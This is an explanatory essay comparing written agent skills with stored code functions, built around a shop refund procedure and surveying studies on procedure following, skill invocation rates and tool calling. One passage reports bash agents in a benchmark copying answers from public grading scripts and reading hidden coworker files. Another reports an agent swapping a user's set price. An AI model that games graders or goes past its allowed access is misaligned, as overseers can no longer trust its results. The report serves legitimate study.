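A reply from the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reports asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models for a program instead of a list of moves. In preliminary tests, the models used under 5,000 tokens to write functions that solved the 15-disk puzzle with "very high accuracy". The objection that the token limit caused the failures is fair for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, because Shojaee and colleagues allowed only 64,000 tokens, fewer than two per move. It is weaker for eight disks, because a list of 255 moves fits easily. So a model may know a procedure well enough to write it as a program and still fail to carry it out move by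 move.

In the other experiment, from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. The models then had to look up the number for each word they were given and keep a running total. Most of them did the first step almost perfectly. But with one word per turn and no written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

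Written reasoning greatly increased how many words a model could total at once. The researchers measured the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, working without written reasoning, couldn't get past six.

Sinha and colleagues also explain why small improvements per step matter so much. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of steps before the chance of a perfect run falls to $s$ is

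$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps if errors were independent, but that assumption is as doubtful here as it was for the refund skill.

The results from 2026 are mixed. Pushkin and Abbé (*LEAD*, March 2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. They asked for one move at a time and took a vote over repeated attempts. GPT-5.2 finished every run with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. With 15 pieces, it was wrong more than half the time on a few particular moves, so voting selected the wrong move.

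GPT-5.2 did better when it could look eight moves ahead and the software compared its overlapping forecasts. It then finished every 15-piece run and 80% of the 17-piece runs, which take 323 moves each. The model is hard to predict from the written strategy because the text doesn't mark any move as difficult. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves.

In May 2026, Panda and colleagues tested Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model than most of the others in their tests. Its accuracy still fell by more than 55 percentage points when procedures grew from 5 steps to 95. These results probably understate what the best agents can now do, because GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, stronger models have appeared since, and none of the tests let the model write and run a program.

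The refund skill's eight steps are also few by these standards, so length alone shouldn't cause a strong model to make mistakes. But the skill includes phrases that need interpretation, such as "confirm that the person asking is the customer", while a supplied puzzle strategy has one right move at each point. A perfect score on the puzzles therefore wouldn't show that the model interprets such phrases the way a human reader does.

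### When the text is wrong

A model that followed every line of a procedure exactly would also follow the bad ones. Suppose the shop's file lists an address for approval requests that belonged to a supervisor who left in March. An agent that sticks to the text would send its request there and wait, while a more sensible agent would see the message bounce, find the new supervisor in the staff directory and ask them instead. With the double charge, the more sensible agent could recognize that the shop meant the 30-day window for returns and ask a person what to do.

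This case for discretion depends on how well models can recognize a bad instruction. In *StepBench* (2026), they had to find an incorrect step in a procedure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.9% when the bad step came first and 77.0% when it came last, and the small model Qwen3 4B scored 27.2% and 59.7%. (The groups contained different procedures, so position may not explain the gap.)

Noticing a mistake in a written procedure is harder for an agent in the middle of a refund, because nobody has told it to look for one. The agent can also override a sound rule that looks out of date. A person predicting its behavior then has to guess which lines it will take for mistakes, with little help from the file.

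Following the text closely can also do harm. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (August 2026), Dong, Gao and colleagues looked for failures that a skill had caused. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two benchmarks and changed only the skill. They examined pairs of runs in which the agent failed with one skill but passed with no skill or with another skill on a similar topic. After they removed duplicates and cases with weak evidence, 125 failures remained.

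Only two of these failures came from applying a skill outside its scope. In 46, the skill was relevant but led the agent to do a required part of the task incorrectly. In 36, the agent left something out, and in 24 it put its work in the wrong place. The researchers searched for failures, so these counts don't measure how often skills cause harm. Agents vary from run to run, so a pass paired with a fail can be luck, although the researchers read the trajectories to check for this.

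The clearest case involved a program that answers questions from documents. The task required several settings to be adjustable, including the choice of language model. An example in the skill showed how to make the text retrieval settings adjustable, but not the choice of model. The agent copied the example and left out the model setting, which it had included in the comparison run. Someone who compared the skill with the task could have predicted this failure.

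Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent passed but used more than twice as much time or text as in the comparison run. The largest group, 67 cases, came from excessive testing and checking. Skills often contain checklists, and agents treated these as mandatory even for small tasks. A reader could foresee much of this extra work from a line such as this one in the paper's sample skill: "Run the full test suite and fix all failures before stopping".

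They advise authors to separate mandatory requirements from examples, defaults and optional steps. In the refund file, an author could require that approval always come before payment but let the agent choose how to contact the customer. The model could still break the approval rule, but a reader would know which choices the shop meant to leave open.

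## What happens when an agent runs a stored program

The code in `refund_order` enforces the approval rule that a model can break in SKILL.md. The line that issues the refund comes after the lines that check the amount and request approval, and Python runs them in that order every time. If the agent calls the function with 205 dollars for the coffee machine, the refund isn't issued until a supervisor approves it.

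Between the call and the returned text, each action depends only on the arguments and on what the shop's other software has returned so far:

$$a_{t+1} = f(x, o_1, \ldots, o_t).$$

Here $a_{t+1}$ is the program's next action, $x$ is the arguments, and $o_1$ to $o_t$ are the results of its earlier actions. The code defines $f$, so a reader can work out $f$ from the file. `refund_order` has five routes but returns one of four texts, because it can pay either with approval or without needing it. Someone who knows the facts of the case and what the supervisor will say can predict the route.

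### Voyager and its library of programs

A person wrote `refund_order`, but an agent can also write its own skills. An early and influential example comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as smelting five pieces of raw iron.
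2. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. The software turns this suggestion and recent feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. It then retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function can use basic commands, such as one for mining a block, and can also call the retrieved programs.
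4. The software runs the function in the game and collects error messages and progress reports, such as a note that the agent needs seven more iron ingots. A second instance of GPT-4 looks at the agent's state, including what it is carrying, and judges whether it has done the task.
5. If the judge says no, GPT-4 revises the function, for up to four rounds in all. If the judge says yes, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the software stores the two together.

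Later programs build on earlier ones. For instance, the stored program for smelting iron calls `craftFurnace` if the agent has no furnace, so a reader who wants to predict what the smelting program will do has to read `craftFurnace` too.

To test the library, Wang, Xie and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the system. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with three attempts at each. The full system succeeded every time, after 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library it needed 26 to 36 rounds, and one of its attempts to make a diamond pickaxe failed. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with it and in none without it.

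Agents with and without the library took about equally long to make their first wooden and stone tools. Only the full system made a diamond tool, and it did so in one run. These results are rough because each condition had only three runs.

The paper also prints five of the stored programs, and a reader can predict some odd behavior from them. The program for filling a bucket searches for water for up to 60 seconds and stops if there isn't any. The program for catching fish repeats the same search until it finds water, so in a large desert the agent would keep walking indefinitely. The prompt included instructions not to write infinite loops and to vary the direction of searches at random instead of always using one particular diagonal. Both programs use that diagonal. GPT-4 seems to have ignored the instruction about direction, but the stored files show which way the agent will walk.

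The program for making planks has a bug. It chooses the kind of plank by checking which kind of log the agent is carrying. If the agent has no log, the program mines one but doesn't repeat the check, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined kind and fails. A second call would succeed because the agent would then have a log. Voyager stores a program after one successful run, which takes only one route through the code, so this program could easily have passed its test if the agent happened to be carrying a log at the time.

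The judge also made mistakes. It sometimes failed to recognize that an agent holding spider string had killed a spider. That error only wastes a good program, but the opposite error would put a bad one in the library. Still, the agent discovered 73% fewer items without the judge.

### Code written for one occasion

Voyager writes a new function for each task, using stored functions as parts. Other agents write code without storing it. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a method in which every action is a piece of Python. The model writes a few lines, the interpreter runs them, and the model reads the output or error message before writing more.

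A CodeAct agent and an agent that calls `refund_order` both act through Python, but it is much easier to know beforehand what `refund_order` will do, because its code stays the same between calls. A CodeAct agent writes new scripts, and it might write one on Monday that checks the purchase date before paying and another on Tuesday that leaves the check out. Each script runs exactly as written, but the model decides what to write. If the harness allows it, a person could read a script before it runs and predict what it will do, but they would have to do this for every new script.

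Wang, Chen and colleagues designed CodeAct to raise success rates. The usual alternative was to have the model request one action at a time in JSON, with labelled fields for the tool's name and arguments. They compared code with JSON and plain text on 82 tasks, most of which required several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models.

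Much of the advantage came from combining calls. A script can pass one tool's output to another or repeat a call for every item in a list, while a JSON request makes one call. On a separate test of single calls, the same version of GPT-4 did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%).

These models are now old, but the method has become a standard product feature called "programmatic tool calling". According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes Python that calls a developer's tools as functions. The code pauses at each call, the developer's software supplies the result, and the code continues. Only the final output enters Claude's context. This keeps a lot of text out of the context, but Claude can't notice something strange in an intermediate result unless its script prints it. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence,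 the feature left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more.

Newer comparisons are less one-sided than CodeAct's. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks. Scripts did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models, but the average over all 14 was 77.0% for scripts and 78.6% for JSON. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lowered the average for scripts. They often wrote the escape code for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made any script longer than one line fail. Without these three models, the averages are 82.3% for scripts and 78.0% for JSON.

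A stored function that has already run can't fail in this way, because nobody has to write it again. The test also provides little evidence about working programs in general, because it measured whether models made the right calls to functions that only returned their arguments.

The study includes a good demonstration of what a loop is worth. When a task needed up to 70 separate calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made them all in JSON. At 72 it made them all in only 75% of the tests, and at 100 it never did. With a script it made all 100 every time. (GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in JSON too, so this isn't a limit of the format as such.)

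But a loop only helps if the model writes one. When asked which countries had the largest populations, models often answered from memory, and frequently got the answer right, without calling the function that looks populations up. Someone who expected the agent to consult the data would have been wrong. If the agent had instead run a stored function that included the lookup, it would have consulted the data as expected.

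Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more realistic work in *Is Bash All You Need?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a set of 174 tasks at a simulated software company and another of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Some agents called tools one at a time, some wrote programs that could use only those tools, and some wrote commands for bash, a command line that can run almost any program. Compared with calling tools one at a time, bash raised scores by 24.6 percentage points on the software company tasks and 6.2 points on the other set. The restricted programs raised scores by 3.5 points on the software company tasks and made no clear difference on the other set.

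The bash agents also had the most ways to do something unexpected. During development, some of them took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and some read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the runs they report. An agent that could only send messages and open a few kinds of file would not need those blocks.

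In another condition, agents with bash could save scripts for later tasks, much as Voyager did. This time the library brought no detectable gain. The agents reused 42 of the 75 scripts they created. For Opus, calls to reused scripts succeeded about as often as new code, around 95% of the time. For GPT-5.5, they succeeded less often, 80% against 86% on the professional tasks, though much of that gap came from calls whose arguments the scripts rejected.

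So a current model may be able to rewrite a useful script whenever it needs one, which GPT-4 could not reliably do in 2023. Storing the script still helps a person predict what the agent will do, because the script exists before the task does. That advantage disappears if the agent can edit its library. The agents in this experiment could overwrite their scripts, so a shop that wanted a fixed procedure would have to prevent the agent from changing the file.

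### What can still vary during a run

Suppose two calls to `refund_order` with the same arguments run differently. If the code and the interpreter are unchanged, the difference must come from the results $o_1$ to $o_t$, which can introduce a lot of variation.

Network faults are a common cause. The shop's payment system may be slow to answer, so a programmer might write `issue_refund` like this:

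```python
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.refund(order.id, amount)
        except TimeoutError:
            pass
    raise RuntimeError("no answer from payments")
```

The limit is fixed: the function sends at most three requests. The number of refunds isn't. A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time, and the payment system may have paid anyway. A customer who is owed 190 dollars could receive nothing, 190, 380 or 570. None of this would trigger the approval check, which came earlier and saw 190. If all three requests time out, the function stops with an error, and the log entry and the notification never happen, whatever the customer received. (The usual remedy is to send the same reference number with every attempt, so that the payment system can recognize a repeat.)

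Someone who reads the code carefully can foresee all of these outcomes, but not which one will happen. When the agent writes new code, even the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance. In Anthropic's system, if a tool doesn't respond within about four minutes, a timeout error occurs inside Claude's script. Claude then sees the error and typically tries again, but the number of retries depends on the model.

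Web pages change too. If `find_order` reads order numbers from a page in the shop's back office, a redesign can leave it unable to find them. In the experiments that compare text with code, at least one web skill broke when researchers used it on a new site. A changed page may stop the program with an error or give it a wrong value that nobody notices.

Updates to software libraries can also change what a stored program does, and these changes are less noticeable. `days_since` probably relies on a library for handling dates. If a new version of that library counts calendar days instead of 24-hour periods, `refund_order` gives a different answer for a purchase right at the edge of the 30-day window, even though its own code hasn't changed.

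Developers can remove some of this variation by keeping the environment constant as well as the code. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a runtime that starts fresh for every program and allows no package installation or direct network access. Mak and colleagues ran their professional tasks on a fixed version of the benchmark's software from June 2026, partly because a later version relied on paid financial data. A shop can also fix its library versions, but it can't stop its customers, its bank or other companies' websites from changing.

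Programs can also make random choices on purpose. If the function picked one of four supervisors at random to approve each large refund, someone reading the code could list the four supervisors but couldn't predict which one it would pick. Programmers can make such choices repeatable by setting a seed, the number from which a program generates its random values.

Finally, a program can call a model. For example, `confirm_identity` might send the customer's answers to a language model to check whether they match the account. That step is about as hard to predict as step 2 of the written skill. But the model can only return yes or no, and the code determines what happens after each. If the answer is no, the customer gets no refund from this call, even if the model might otherwise have granted one.

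The same uncertainty has a different effect if the model writes the whole script, because the model then chooses both the questions and what follows from the answers. When an action changes data or needs approval, OpenAI advises developers to have models call tools directly by default, rather than from a script, so that it stays clear who authorized what. This is sensible for code that nobody has reviewed. It applies less to `refund_order`, because the shop has already decided when approval is needed, and splitting the function into separate calls would give that decision back to the model.

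### Code skills in NetHack

Stored programs should help most when an agent would otherwise have to make a very long series of small decisions. NetHack is an extreme case, where even throwing a weapon takes separate keystrokes for the command, the item and the direction. Cupiał and colleagues wrote 78 Python skills for the game as part of a library called CodeHack, which they released with a study in September 2026.

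Fourteen models were tested with three sets of actions: primitive actions only, skills only, and both. Each game lasted at most 5,000 steps. The main measure, progression, is an estimate from 0% to 100% of how likely a player who got as far as the agent would be to win eventually, based on records of human games. One estimate is made from the deepest dungeon level the agent reached and another from its highest experience level, and the higher of the two is used.

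| Available actions | Progression | Deepest dungeon level | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions only | 0.69% | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Skills and primitive actions | 1.88% | 2.79 | $1.36 |
| Skills only | 1.98% | 2.88 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progression, with 5.1 times fewer model calls per game. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without. Even with skills, it was still far from winning, with an average progression of 4.64%.

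This experiment compares code skills with primitive actions, not with prose. None of the agents received the 78 procedures as written instructions, so the results can't show that code is better than text, or how much of the gain comes from code. The researchers used human knowledge of NetHack to design the skills, and some of that knowledge might have helped just as much in a written guide. A direct test would give one group of agents the programs and another group the same procedures in English, with primitive actions to carry them out.

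The experiment also measures success, not whether anyone could forecast the agent's moves. Every game generates a new dungeon, so a reader of `goto_room` can't list its steps without seeing the map. The reader can still say that the program will end when the agent arrives or can't get any further, when an interruption stops the program, or when the game ends.

### When no stored program fits

In the vault game, no skill could drop the gold that the guard demanded. GPT-5 needed only four primitive actions to get out, two to drop the gold and two to walk along the corridor, but before finding them it opened and cancelled unrelated menus and walked north and back south.

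In another case, a suitable skill existed but didn't work. GPT-5 called `fight_ranged` against a gas spore, a monster that is best killed from a distance. The skill reported that the agent had no ranged weapon, and it took no action. The agent had a javelin, but the program apparently didn't count it as a ranged weapon. GPT-5 threw the javelin with three primitive actions, killed the spore and used `pickup_weapon` to recover its weapons.

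Cupiał and colleagues chose these two games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often such rescues succeed. The researchers also observed that GPT-5 sometimes switches to primitive actions too late or uses them aimlessly.

To study gaps more systematically, they sorted the skills into five families and removed one family at a time. They ran 64 games for each condition, with Gemma 4 31B as the model. Agents that could fall back on primitive actions generally lost less than agents that had only skills. But removing the exploration and navigation skills, which included those for using stairs, did the most damage even when the agent could still walk one step at a time.

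Agents with access to both skills and primitive actions do slightly worse on average and cost more than agents with skills alone, since the model has to decide at every turn which kind of action to use. The mixed agents averaged 95% of the progression of the skills-only agents at 2.3 times the cost. The effect varied greatly between models, and a weak model can lose most of the benefit of skills. Qwen 3.5 27B did slightly better with both, while Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.89% with skills alone to 0.13% with both, close to the zero it scored with primitive actions alone.

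The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the game with both skills and primitive actions available. Its play improved a great deal, and the typical game came to consist mostly of skills. But primitive actions still made up 32% of all its calls, compared with 33% before training. The main change in its calls was a large drop in invalid commands.

For the refund agent, primitive actions would be the separate functions inside `refund_order`, such as `find_order`, `get_approval` and `issue_refund`. If the agent can call all of them directly, it can work around a gap in the program, but it can also pay without approval. The steps are then guaranteed to run in sequence only when the agent chooses to use the stored program. A compromise is to let the agent call the lookup functions directly but make `issue_refund` available only through `refund_order`. If the agent couldn't find an order, it could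 then search in other ways, but every refund would still have to pass the 200-dollar check.

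## Whether the agent uses the skill at all

If a shop issues refunds only through `refund_order`, no large refund will skip the approval check, but the agent may still fail to call the function for a customer who deserves a refund. An agent with the written skill may likewise never open the file, and then the eight steps don't influence what it does. If the agent opens the file for half of the requests and follows every step in those runs, the shop still can't predict from them what it will do in the other half.

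The model sees a written skill's name and description and decides whether to load the rest. If there are too many skills to list, it has to search for them first. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, had Claude Opus 4.6 search a collection of 34,198 skills, including those people had prepared for the test tasks. With the best search method, the top five results contained 65.5% of the prepared skills on average.

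A code skill reaches the model in much the same way. The harness lists the function among the available actions, with a description and its parameters, or retrieves a few functions that look relevant, as Voyager does. But calling a function commits the agent to more than opening a written skill does. An agent that opens SKILL.md by mistake has only added text to its context and can still ignore it, whereas a mistaken call to `refund_order` starts the procedure and may issue a refund.

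A good result doesn't prove that the agent used the skill. *mimeo* (2026) tested skills compiled from experts' public work. When the agent could choose whether to open the skill, it did so in only 5 of 16 runs, yet the average score was 97.9%, compared with 95.7% when the skill's text was always in the context.

### Invocation rates in SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of invocation rates. Its latest version has 87 tasks, and each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with skills and three times without. Every skill has a SKILL.md file, and some also include scripts. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them itself. A run counts as an invocation if the agent read or used at least one of the task's own skills.

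The table shows eight of the 18 combinations. The figures for success without invocation are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and harness | Invocation rate | Success in all runs | Success with invocation | Success without invocation | Success with no skills available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 99.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% | Both of 2 runs | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 92.0% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 55% | 51.5% |
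| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 90.4% | 60.8% | 63.0% | 40% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 74.3% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 48% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 68.2% | 61.2% | 63.9% | 55% | 43.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenHands | 57.9% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 49% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 54.0% | 52.8% | 68.7% | 34% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 46.4% | 20.1% | 29.8% | 12% | 16.0% |

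Whether an agent uses a skill can depend heavily on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a skill in 90.4% of runs in Google's own harness and 54.0% in OpenHands, with the same tasks and skills. Knowing the skill's contents and the model is therefore not enough to predict how likely the agent is to open the skill.

These rates also overstate how fully agents use the skills they are given, because one skill is enough to count and 64 of the 87 tasks come with several. Liu and colleagues found that on 84 tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in 62% of runs but loaded all of a task's skills in only 49%. When they added distracting skills to bring each task's total to five, the share of runs in which it loaded all the relevant ones fell to 31%.

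Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the main obstacle, since many runs fail after the agent has opened it. This is a fair claim about success, as GPT-5.5 in Codex used a skill in nearly every run and still failed a third of them. But when predicting what an agent will do, a skipped skill matters even if the run succeeds, because the skill's instructions can't have guided the agent. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code skipped the skills in 32% of its runs.

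Skills that agents write for themselves may fare worse. In three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, such skills lowered success by 8 to 12 percentage points. They examined 12 of these runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. They chose runs with extreme results, so the share across all runs could be quite different.

### Why success with invocation is misleading

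In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 68.7% of the runs where it used a skill and 52.8% of all runs. The model chose when to use a skill, so it might not have reached 68.7% by using one every time. It may have opened skills mostly where the description closely matched the task, and those are probably the tasks where skills help most. A different model might skip the skill on tasks it finds easy.

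Opus 4.7 in Claude Code seems to do something like that. It succeeded in about 55% of the runs where it opened no skill, but only 43% of the runs where none was available. It can hardly have learned the procedure from a file it never opened, so either the tasks where it opened no skill were easier or the descriptions alone helped somewhat.

Comparing runs where an agent used a skill with runs where it didn't can make a helpful skill library look harmful. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a library of skills for a test of multi-turn function calling. The model succeeded in 13.4% of the runs where it used a skill and 22.8% of those where it didn't, but its overall success rate rose from 14.1% without the library to 18.5% with it. Discussing a similar result, the researchers say agents may use skills in harder or more uncertain cases, so using a skill didn't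 necessarily cause the failures.

A fairer test runs the agent up to some point, then makes one copy use the skill and another skip it. Chen, Lin and colleagues did this with a small model on simulated household tasks to produce training data. If only one copy succeeded, it won, and if both did, the shorter run won. At points where the model itself had decided to use a skill, the copy that used it won only 31% of the pairs the researchers kept, so many of those decisions apparently didn't help.

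### Repeating the same request

Three runs per task are too few to tell whether an agent skips a skill by chance or every time. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating identical requests to find out. It is a registered report, which sets out the design before data collection, so it has no invocation rates yet. The design calls for 20,400 trials with two models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in each of four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi.

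The tasks cover four categories of software work (construction, testing, quality and security), and all involve the same small web server. In the construction task, for example, the agent has to make the server read the headers sent with each request. By default, the agent has one skill that fits the task and three that don't. An invocation counts only if the agent receives text from the skill's SKILL.md file.

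Before the main trials, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must invoke the right skill in 60 out of 60 runs for each category. If its true rate were 95%, it would pass only about 5% of the time ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$), so passing is good evidence of a higher rate. Lee and colleagues will then vary the detail in the skill's name and description, the number of other skills (up to 139), the wording of the request, and instructions for or against using skills. Most of these conditions get only ten trials each, so two of them must differ by at least 40 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

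Missed invocations add up when a job needs several skills. If an agent has to make four independent decisions to use a skill, and makes each one correctly with probability 0.6, it uses all four with probability

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13.$$

An agent's decisions about whether to use a skill may not be independent, just as the steps of a procedure may not be, and the agent may notice later that it has missed one.

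A skill's description seems likely to affect whether the agent loads it. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), an agent that was free to load a skill never did so in 75 runs on one benchmark. On another, it loaded skills with the same description in 21 and 37 of 120 runs. When an optimizer didn't keep that description, the agent loaded its skills in 67 and 79 of 120 runs.

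In one test in *Skill Roulette*, the agent gets the construction task, which doesn't ask it to run the project's tests or update the explanatory notes in the code. In some runs it has a skill for one of these actions, and in the others it has no skills. The researchers will record whether the agent takes the action, regardless of whether it invokes the skill.

An agent can do what a skill prescribes without opening it, and an invocation rate would miss these cases. The refund skill's description mentions a 30-day policy, so the agent might turn down a customer after 45 days based on that alone. It might also confirm the customer's identity without any skill, because that is a sensible thing to do.

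### Call rates for code skills

Measurements for code skills are less complete. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave Claude Code a function that lists the files connected to a given file in a program. The prompt included an instruction to call the function before editing anything, but the agent called it in only 37 of 88 runs (42%).

How often the agent called the function depended heavily on the task. The rate was 22% when a keyword search would find the right files and 0% when chains of imports linked them, although the function was designed for those links. After Paipuru improved the prompt, the agent called the function in all 31 runs of the tasks where no search would reveal the connection.

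Agents that called the function opened 99.5% of the files they needed, compared with 80.2% for agents that didn't. But nearly all of the calls came from hidden-link tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the function's effect. On those tasks alone, agents with the function opened 99.4% of the files, while a separate group without it opened 76.2%, which is better evidence that the function helped.

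Other studies measure something slightly different:

- *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that agents relied exclusively on the tools attached for them in 6 of 21 runs.
- In *SkillAny* (2026), a web agent invoked skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the site. This isn't the share of runs with a call, and a single call can replace many clicks.
- Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, offered agents 158 tools alongside clicking and typing. The best "tool invocation rate" was 36.3%, but the measure counts only successful tasks, and it gives credit for not using a tool where none would help. An agent that called the right tool every time and then failed every task would score zero.

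No study seems to have offered agents the same procedure as both code and written instructions and counted how often they used each. Paipuru's 42% is lower than most of the rates in SkillsBench, but the tasks and models differ, and a function that looks up files is closer to a tool than to a skill. In either format, the model decides whether to use the skill based on a description, so the wording and the available alternatives may well matter more than the format.

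A shop can give code an advantage by making `refund_order` the only way for the agent to issue a refund. It can't do the same with SKILL.md, because an agent with separate payment tools can use them without opening the file.

### Skills used in the wrong case or at the wrong time

An agent can also surprise a reader by using a skill when it shouldn't. Chen, Lin and colleagues compared 513 pairs of runs, each pair doing the same task once with skills available and once without. Skills turned a failure into a success in 13.5% of the pairs and a success into a failure in 8.4%, though some of these changes could be luck. The rest showed no clear effect. The skills' descriptions matched the task about as well in the harmful cases as in the helpful ones, so a better search for relevant skills wouldn't have prevented most of the harm.

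In one case, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at $150 each. Without skills, the agent placed the order. With them, it invoked a skill for stock orders, looked up the current price of $227.16 and used that instead. The account didn't have enough money to buy the shares at that price. The skill included a reminder to keep any price the user had set, so someone who had read it would have predicted that the agent would keep the $150 price.

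In one household task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. It invoked the right skill too early, before it had picked up the lamp, and nothing happened. It kept trying until it ran out of steps.

Another agent only had to put a tomato on a microwave, but it unnecessarily invoked a skill for heating objects four times. Two of the calls failed because the agent had put the tomato down, and the task took 18 steps instead of about six. The agent still succeeded, so its success rate would not reflect these mistakes.

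The library in these experiments mixed written and executable skills, and the results don't separate them. For the refund agent, calling a skill by mistake is probably more serious when the skill is code than when it is written. A customer who complains about a broken kettle may want a replacement part, but `refund_order` checks only the customer's identity, the date and the amount, not whether the customer wants a refund.

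Training can improve these decisions. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B partly on pairs of runs in which one copy used a skill and the other skipped it. The model's success rate on the household tasks rose from 75.8% to 86.7%, while its skill calls fell from 2.55 per task to 0.44. Qwen3-14B, trained the same way on function calling, also did better but used skills more often than before.

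### Forced invocation

The harness can apply a skill without leaving the choice to the model. For a written skill, it can put the whole text in the context from the start. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that did this because the rules applied to every coding task. For a code skill, the harness can run the function itself when an event occurs, such as a customer pressing a "request a refund" button.

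Either method sets $P(\text{invoke})$ to 1. With the illustrative numbers for the refund skill, the chance that everything goes as the reader expects rises from 0.71 to 0.78 for the written version and from 0.81 to 0.90 for the code. The other factors don't change, so the model can still skip a step it has read, and somebody still has to supply the right order number.

Telling the model to use a skill is less effective, since Paipuru's agents ignored the instruction in most runs. It can still help. When Liu and colleagues told agents to load every prepared skill, the success rate rose from 51.2% to 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31.6% to 41.2% for a large Qwen model. Kimi K2.5, which already loaded at least one skill in 86% of its runs, did not improve (38.9% before and 38.5% after).

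Pressure to use skills may also lead an agent to pick one that doesn't fit. Lee and colleagues plan to test this by telling agents that they must use the available skills when none of them is relevant. Extra text can also lower performance, even when the agent hasn't made a bad choice. Before the special training, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 71.9% of tasks when Chen, Lin and colleagues put their entire household library into its context, 75.8% when it could choose its skills, and 78.9% with no skills.

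Forced invocation also needs a rule for when to run the skill, and that rule can be wrong. Suppose the harness runs `refund_order` whenever a customer's message contains the words "money back". A customer who asks "Would I get my money back if the kettle broke next year?" could receive a refund for a kettle that works. A model would probably have understood the question. But anyone can read the rule, so a careful reader could have predicted the mistake before it happened.

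## The arguments an agent supplies and its reading of the results

Even when a harness runs `refund_order` automatically, the function needs an order number, an amount and a reason. In most systems the model supplies these and also interprets the result, so someone who knows every line of the function can still wrongly predict what the agent will do.

With the written skill, the agent supplies more arguments and reads more results. An agent that follows SKILL.md may call the shop's software separately for each step, and it has to pass the right order to nearly all of those calls and read each result before going on.

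### Malformed values and wrong ones

Suppose the shop owes a customer 190 dollars for a coffee machine, and the agent gets the call wrong. Whether any software notices depends on the mistake:

| What the agent sends | What is wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| No amount | A required value is missing | A check before the call |
| `amount="lots"` | Text instead of a number | A check before the call |
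| An order number that doesn't exist | Right form, no such order | `find_order`, once the function is running |
| The customer's toaster order | Right form, wrong order | Nothing |
| `amount=19` | Right form, wrong sum | Nothing |

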